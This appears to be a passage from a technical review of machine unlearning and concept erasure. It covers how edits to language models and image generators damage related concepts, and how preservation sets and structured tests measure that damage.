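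An editor could combine this with a taxonomy by adding the target's hypernym to the list of concepts to keep. If Park and colleagues' geometry also holds in the text encoder, P would remove the "animal" part of "bird", so the edit would act only on the difference between "animal" and "bird". Using the hypernym as the replacement doesn't restrict the edit in this way, which may be why mapping "English springer" to "dog" still damaged other dog concepts. The gain might be small, though, because a random constraint did almost as well as a hypernym-based one in Tu and colleagues' experiment.

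### Questions with the same sentence form

Chang and Lee propose that damage in language models spreads mainly between questions with the same sentence form, rather than through overlap between related meanings. They removed knowledge of ten famous people from Llama 3 8B and compared three groups of questions that the model should still be able to answer. For J. K. Rowling, one group would ask about closely connected people, such as Emma Watson, and another about people in the same profession, such as Mark Twain. The third would reuse the wording of the forgotten questions with unrelated people, as in "When was Nelson Mandela born?"

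To compare the form of two questions, they replaced names, dates and titles with a placeholder and counted the edits needed to turn one question into the other. Two questions had the same form if their similarity on this scale was at least 0.75. The other two groups contained only questions that scored 0.4 or less against the forgotten ones.

The next table shows how much of its original score each group lost. The score combines four measures, including word overlap with the right answer and the probability the model gives to that answer. Chang and Lee tuned all four methods so that the model forgot the targets about equally well with each. DPO trains the model to prefer refusals over the answers it is meant to forget.

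| Method | Connected people | Same profession | Same sentence form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 43% | 51% |
| NPO | 43% | 43% | 52% |
| Training to answer "I don't know" | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| DPO | 76% | 70% | 82% |

Questions with the same form lost the most every time, but they usually also ask for the same kind of fact. "When was Nelson Mandela born?" has the same wording as the question about Rowling, and both ask for a date of birth. When Chang and Lee reworded the questions, the gap remained. With gradient ascent, for example, the same-form group lost 56% and a group with different forms lost 49%. If wording alone were responsible, rewording should have removed most of the gap, so some of the damage probably depends on the kind of fact.

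Their second experiment, on TOFU's invented authors, gives less support. Chang and Lee write that same-form questions again lost more, but their printed scores imply that these questions lost less under three of the four methods. With gradient ascent, same-form questions lost 35% and questions about other authors lost 42%. With NPO, the two groups tied. Each group had only 34 questions.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) offers separate evidence that sentence form matters. When an unlearned model was trained on new material, it recovered the forgotten answers more readily if the material shared their sentence form than if it shared their topic. Rewording the forget set in varied ways made the removal more thorough and preserved more of the model's other abilities.

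### Form, words and meaning together

The mechanism itself doesn't favour meaning over form. In any network, a small step of gradient ascent changes the loss on another item by about

η × ⟨g_q, g_f⟩

where g_f and g_q are the gradients of the loss on the two items, the directions in which the weights would have to move to increase it fastest. Those gradients depend on the whole prompt, including its wording, its names and the kind of answer it needs. Two questions can overlap because they concern similar things or because they are nearly the same sentence.

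Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities separately in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*. They removed knowledge of the 1986 *Challenger* disaster from Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion parameters. Some of their test questions have the same form as a question about the disaster, such as how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres. Others share a word with it, such as a question about the depth of the Challenger Deep, an ocean trench. The rest range in topic from the shuttle itself to distantly related accidents and space missions. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly.

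| Questions to keep | Base model | Gradient difference | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence form | 36.0 | 6.0 | 26.0 | 34.0 |
| Shared word | 70.0 | 42.0 | 58.0 | 56.0 |
| Other facts about the shuttle | 44.0 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| Close topics | 36.0 | 13.6 | 20.8 | 37.6 |
| More distant topics | 47.6 | 18.8 | 38.0 | 44.8 |
| General knowledge | 86.0 | 64.0 | 85.0 | 84.0 |

Shared meaning and shared form each explain only part of the damage. Every method did the most harm to other facts about the shuttle, which fits an explanation based on meaning. NPO also harmed close topics more than distant ones. But performance also fell on questions that shared only a form or a word with the target, while general knowledge barely changed under NPO and RMU. RMU harmed the shared-word questions much more than the same-form ones, so the pattern of damage also depends on the method.

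The shared-word questions also come closest so far to testing a word's other senses in a language model. One asks which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger". The base model answered correctly, but all three edited models in the table got it wrong.

These models had trained on an older dataset with less varied questions. When Peleg and colleagues trained models on their own data, which covers different question forms, shared words and degrees of closeness, gradient difference's average score on all the questions the model should still answer rose from 23.8% to 45.2%. The base model scored 51.1%. NPO's average barely changed, going from 40.8% to 39.8%. Some of the damage that testers attribute to an unlearning method may therefore come from a narrow retain set.

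Form also affects under-erasure. After NPO with the older data, the model still revealed 16% of the target facts when asked directly, and 92% when the question gave the fact and asked for the event.

### Tests that reuse one template

Using the same template for siblings and unrelated controls makes them comparable, but a language-model test then measures the sibling effect under only one wording. Chang and Lee found the largest losses where both form and subject matched the forget set, so the sibling effect may change with the template. If the template differs from the forget set's wording, the test may also miss damage that users would see when they phrase questions the way the forget set does.

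The solution is to test both groups with both kinds of wording. In an invented example, an edit removes the English springer from a language model, and scores fall by these amounts:

| Question about | Template from the forget set | New template |
|---|---|---|
| Clumber spaniel | 40 points | 15 points |
| Bassoon | 25 points | 2 points |

The familiar template adds 23 to 25 points of damage, and being a spaniel adds 13 to 15. A tester who used only the familiar template would report 40 points of damage to the Clumber, most of it due to wording. If that template reduced both scores to zero, the sibling effect would disappear from the first column, and the tester would need the new template to detect it.

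Two more versions of each question are needed to separate the effect of wording from the effect of the kind of fact. If the forget set includes "When was J. K. Rowling born?", one version could be "What is Nelson Mandela's date of birth?", which asks for the same kind of fact in different words. The other could be "Where was Nelson Mandela born?", which keeps most of the wording but asks for a place instead of a date.

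Wording is less likely to explain the damage to siblings in image generators. Tests usually put every concept into the same short prompt, so a shared template can't explain why pictures of Clumber spaniels got worse while pictures of school buses did not. Shared words in the names, such as "springer", could still explain some cases.

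## Structured tests compared with ad hoc preservation sets

A preservation set can contain exactly the right items and still hide the damage to them. Suppose an edit removes the English springer, and ten related breeds each lose 30 points. If those breeds are ten of the 1,000 items in a preservation set and nothing else changes, the average score falls by only

10 × 30 / 1,000 = 0.3 points

With ten pictures of each item and a base model that gets 80% of them right, chance alone would typically shift the difference between the two averages by about 0.6 points. A larger set with the same mix of items would measure the drop more precisely, but the drop would still be 0.3 points. If the tester scores the ten breeds separately, the drop is 30 points, and chance would typically shift the difference by only about 6 points.

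Researchers pick an *ad hoc* preservation set by hand or borrow it from an existing benchmark, and they usually report a single average for it. In a structured test, they sort the items by relation to the target or distance from it, and score each group separately.

### Safe questions next to hazardous ones

Dilution on this scale happens in real language models. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) extended WMDP with harmless questions close to the hazardous ones. For biology, the paper used GPT-5.2 to identify 25 categories in WMDP's questions and write four safe questions for each, at a similar technical level and in similar language. The table shows scores for the language model Zephyr 7B before and after four of the five unlearning methods the paper tested. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO.

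| Method | Hazardous biology | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU, school and college biology | Safe questions close to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 65.9% | 58.7% | 72.0% | 98% |
| RMU | 31.7% | 57.6% | 69.2% | 47% |
| ELM | 26.6% | 52.8% | 46.3% | 28% |
| NPO | 25.3% | 42.3% | 37.4% | 26% |
| SimNPO | 45.6% | 47.4% | 60.1% | 67% |

RMU lowered the average MMLU score by only about 1 point and the score on MMLU's biology questions by about 3, but it lowered the score on the close questions by 51 points, with a margin of error of about 10. Of the five methods, RMU scores best on MMLU and SimNPO scores best on the close questions. But SimNPO also removed the smallest amount of hazardous knowledge, and a weaker edit usually does less damage.

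Similar wording may account for some of the 51 points. The safe questions resemble the hazardous ones in phrasing as well as subject, and Chang and Lee found that shared phrasing can add to the damage. MMLU does detect severe damage. When Diamant and colleagues applied RMU to Llama 3 8B instead, the average MMLU score fell from 60.1% to 40.2%.

### The same generators scored both ways

The best direct comparison is in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, where Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) used seven methods to remove ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten cartoon and game characters and three kinds of unsafe content from the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. For a broad test, they generated pictures from 30,000 COCO captions and calculated FID. For a close test, they took the 100 WordNet entries that CLIP rated closest to each target, generated ten pictures of each, and counted how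 many showed the requested thing. They ignored WordNet's hierarchy, so the results can't separate siblings from hypernyms.

Averaged over all the edited models, MACE's FID barely changed, from 13.2 to 13.3, but its score on close neighbours, averaged over the four categories, fell from 0.592 to 0.306. Comparing these averages exaggerates the contrast, because unsafe content, on which MACE did badly, makes up a quarter of the neighbour average but very little of the FID average. The next table leaves out unsafe content and averages each score over the other 30 targets. ImageReward is a model that rates how well a picture fits its prompt, and is applied here to the COCO pictures. SLD steers each picture away from the target during generation, and SA (Selective Amnesia) retrains the model with techniques for preserving older knowledge.

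| Method | FID (lower is better) | ImageReward (higher is better) | Close neighbours recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.2 | 0.17 | 58.6% |
| Concept Ablation | 13.5 | 0.13 | 55.2% |
| UCE | 13.8 | 0.19 | 52.3% |
| SLD | 16.1 | 0.07 | 48.9% |
| MACE | 13.0 | 0.01 | 36.4% |
| Receler | 15.0 | 0.03 | 31.3% |
| ESD | 14.1 | −0.01 | 30.6% |
| SA | 25.6 | −0.17 | 14.2% |

MACE has the best FID in the table, slightly better than the base model's, but it lost more than a third of its recognisable neighbours. SLD ranks second from last on FID and third on preserving neighbours. A developer who chose between these two methods by FID would pick the one that did more damage to concepts close to the target.

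The ImageReward column complicates the case for structured tests. Its scores come from the same broad captions as FID, yet they rank the seven methods in almost the same order as the neighbour test, so much of the problem seems to lie in FID rather than the captions. A broad set with a better measure can show which method does more damage, but the average doesn't show which concepts were damaged.

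The neighbour test has no unrelated words scored in the same way, so it doesn't show that neighbours lost more than other concepts. The base model also drew many of the neighbours badly, getting only 35% of its Luigi pictures right, for example, and concepts it draws badly tend to get worse whatever the target is. The neighbour test does need far fewer pictures, 1,000 per target instead of 30,000.

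### Bananas and lemons

In this benchmark, models edited to remove Pikachu, the yellow cartoon character, also got worse at drawing yellow fruit, which is a problem for anyone who relies on a taxonomy to predict spillover. The base model drew a recognisable banana in eight pictures out of ten, and the edited models did so in one to six. For lemons, the score fell from nine to between one and eight. In the examples Moon and colleagues show, MACE's bananas were the wrong colour.

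They chose these words by hand to illustrate the problem, and ten pictures per word is very few. MACE's fall from eight to four on bananas could easily be chance, but Receler's fall from eight to one probably isn't. MACE's FID after removing Pikachu was 13.0, which didn't indicate a problem, but its score on all 100 neighbours fell from 76.5% to 62.0%.

A hand-made list of Pikachu's siblings would contain other cartoon characters, not fruit. CLIP found the fruit because it responds to appearance as well as meaning. Alternatively, a tester could list Pikachu's most obvious features, such as being yellow, and use feature norms to find everyday objects that share them.

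### Comparing the four approaches

| | Taxonomy | Human norms | Model-based distance | Ad hoc sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All four relations, for words it lists | Mostly everyday objects | Any name or passage | Whatever the makers chose |
| Cost | Low, plus some checking by hand | Low for existing norms, high for new ones | Low for distances, higher for new questions | Lowest, if the set already exists |
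| Reproducibility | High, with the version and synset stated | High | Depends on the model and cut-off | High for standard sets, low for hand-picked ones |
| Independence from the edited model | High | High | Low to moderate | Usually high |
| Fit to real targets | Weak for brands and characters | Weak | Good, after checking | Good for some people and hazardous subjects |

Ad hoc sets sometimes cover several relations by chance. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) removes Snoopy, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob, then checks Pikachu, "dog" and "legislator". For Snoopy, a cartoon beagle, these are a sibling, a hypernym and an unrelated control. But with only one item per relation, a bad result could be due to the relation or just to the chosen word.

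Model-based distance gives a longer list of neighbours, but the list's length depends on an arbitrary cut-off, so publishing the final list matters more than publishing the formula. When Wang and colleagues raised the cut-off from the 10th to the 50th percentile of distances, "castle" went from one neighbour to nine and "horse" from three to nine.

Moon and colleagues left ordinary objects out of their benchmark because few developers would want to remove something as general as a car. WordNet and the norms cover ordinary objects best, but results for them may not carry over to names. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) found that most methods could remove proper names from an image generator, while common nouns such as "cat" and "dog" were sometimes difficult to remove.

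When the target is a person, links between pages or facts can replace a taxonomy. *Opt-Out* (2024) finds people whose Wikipedia pages link to the target's page and are linked from it, then selects the ten with the most page views. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* samples 30 facts within three database links of the target fact's subject or object. Other laboratories can repeat both procedures, but someone still has to label how each neighbour relates to the target. Bushipaka et al. (2025), in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, give Leonardo Bruni and Petrarch as neighbours of Benedetto Varchi, an Italian historian, because they share his field, country and rough period. A taxonomy that listed all three under "historian" would record only the shared field.

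For hazardous subjects, the boundary between what to remove and what to keep depends on use rather than meaning. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, gives the example of Botox, which doctors use to treat migraines but which also comes up in discussions of biological weapons. No taxonomy or similarity rating can separate the two uses, so someone with relevant expertise must do it. The survey also warns that researchers often choose forget and retain sets with very little overlap, which makes unlearning look better than it is.

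### Training on the test

Many methods, including FADE, now protect a target's neighbours during training. This is a sensible way to limit damage, but it makes any test that uses the same neighbours unreliable.

When Peleg and colleagues used NPO to remove the *Challenger* disaster from Llama 3.2, the score on close-topic questions from the retain set rose from 27.7% to 76.5%, but the score on new questions about equally close topics fell by about 15 points. A tester who reused the training questions would have reported a large improvement where the edit had done damage. The general-knowledge score barely changed, so it would not have shown the damage either.

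New questions on the protected topics may not be enough to measure spillover. Peleg and colleagues sorted topics into 16 tiers by closeness to the removed subject and kept the five most distant for testing only. They used gradient difference to remove four subjects in turn from two language models. Llama 3.2 lost 5.3 points on tiers 1 to 10, which the training protected, but 10.2 points on the more distant, unprotected tiers. Ministral 3 lost 14.3 and 20.2 points. The distant topics started from higher scores, so they could fall further, but protection probably explains part of why the nearer topics lost less. A damage curve that mixed the two groups would misleadingly show damage rising with distance.

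*Adaptive neighbourhood sampling*, which Xu and colleagues introduced in October 2026, deliberately concentrates training on the nearest neighbours. They rank the examples in the retain set by distance from the forget set, using the language model's own representations. The example at rank r then gets the weight

w = 1 + β × max(0, 1 − r / (αN))

where N is the number of retained examples, α is the share that counts as nearby, and β sets the extra emphasis. With α at 10% and β at 3, training uses the closest example about four times as often as a distant one, and an example halfway through the nearby group two and a half times as often.

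Adding this step raised the neighbour score on RWKU from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another, and hardly changed how well the targets were removed. The base model scored 87.6, so most of the damage remained. Xu and colleagues don't explain how they kept the neighbours used in training apart from those in the test, so some of the gain may come from training on neighbours that were also in the test.

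The same risk exists in image generators. Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, search Wikipedia titles for a target's neighbours, rank them by CLIP similarity, and adjust the edit to protect them. They test the method on dog breeds and flowers. If the search for neighbours of the bluetick, a hunting dog, returns breeds that are also in the test, the score for those breeds is weak evidence of how the edit affects unprotected ones. Even with this protection, accuracy on the other breeds fell from 100% to 76%.

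A test can also influence a method through the choice of settings. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) chooses settings for its unlearning method using a score that includes RWKU's neighbour questions, though its main results rely on a separate evaluation. Trying many settings and keeping the one with the best neighbour score favours settings that suit those particular neighbours.

To prevent both problems, researchers should divide the neighbours into three groups before any training, one for the retain set, one for choosing settings and one for the final test. They should divide by concept, so that all questions about the Clumber spaniel fall in the same group. For a target with as few siblings as the English springer, they would have to use more distant spaniels to fill all three groups.

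### A minimal report

Some studies already report more than one average. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) separates concepts in the target's own domain from general captions, and scores each erased concept before averaging. A fuller report would divide the first group by relation and add controls. In an invented example, a tester removes 20 animals and objects from an image generator, one at a time:

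| Relation | Loss | Loss on matched controls | Extra loss (95% interval) | Worst-hit item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings | 24 points | 3 points | 21 (15 to 27) | Welsh springer, 62 points |
| Hypernyms | 6 points | 2 points | 4 (−1 to 9) | Spaniel, 19 points |
| Other senses | 9 points | 4 points | 5 (1 to 9) | Crane (machine), 38 points |
| Random sample | 3 points | – | – | Oboe, 31 points |

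Hyponyms belong in a separate table with the target's own score, so that readers can see how thorough the edit was.

The intervals should treat each target as one unit. All of Pikachu's neighbours come from the same edited model, so a harsh edit degrades all of them. In MACE's results for the ten characters in Moon and colleagues' benchmark, the average loss on neighbours is 19.3 points. Treating all 10,000 pictures from each side of the comparison as independent gives a margin of error of about 1.4 points, but calculating one loss per character and using the spread among the ten gives about 2.5. Even this may be too narrow, because some words, such as "minion", are neighbours of more than one character.

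Repeating the edit would show how much the results depend on the training run. In *RA²*, one score for adjacent knowledge ranged from 41.8 to 52.0, with no steady trend, as the retain set shrank from 500 different passages to as few as 25. A difference of a few points between two methods, each trained once, could be the same kind of variation.

The worst-hit items need their own column because an average over siblings can hide a single ruined concept, just as an average over 1,000 items can hide ten. *SALMUBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that link pictures with text, sets a partial precedent by separately scoring the 10% of retained associations that were weakest before unlearning. That score covers fragile items but could miss a strong association that the edit destroys.

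Some of the largest drops picked out after a test will be due to chance. If an edit did no harm to 100 concepts that the model draws correctly 80% of the time, and the tester compared ten pictures of each concept from each model, two or three concepts would still appear to lose 40 percentage points or more. The tester should therefore use both models to generate new pictures of the concepts with the largest drops, and report the second result.
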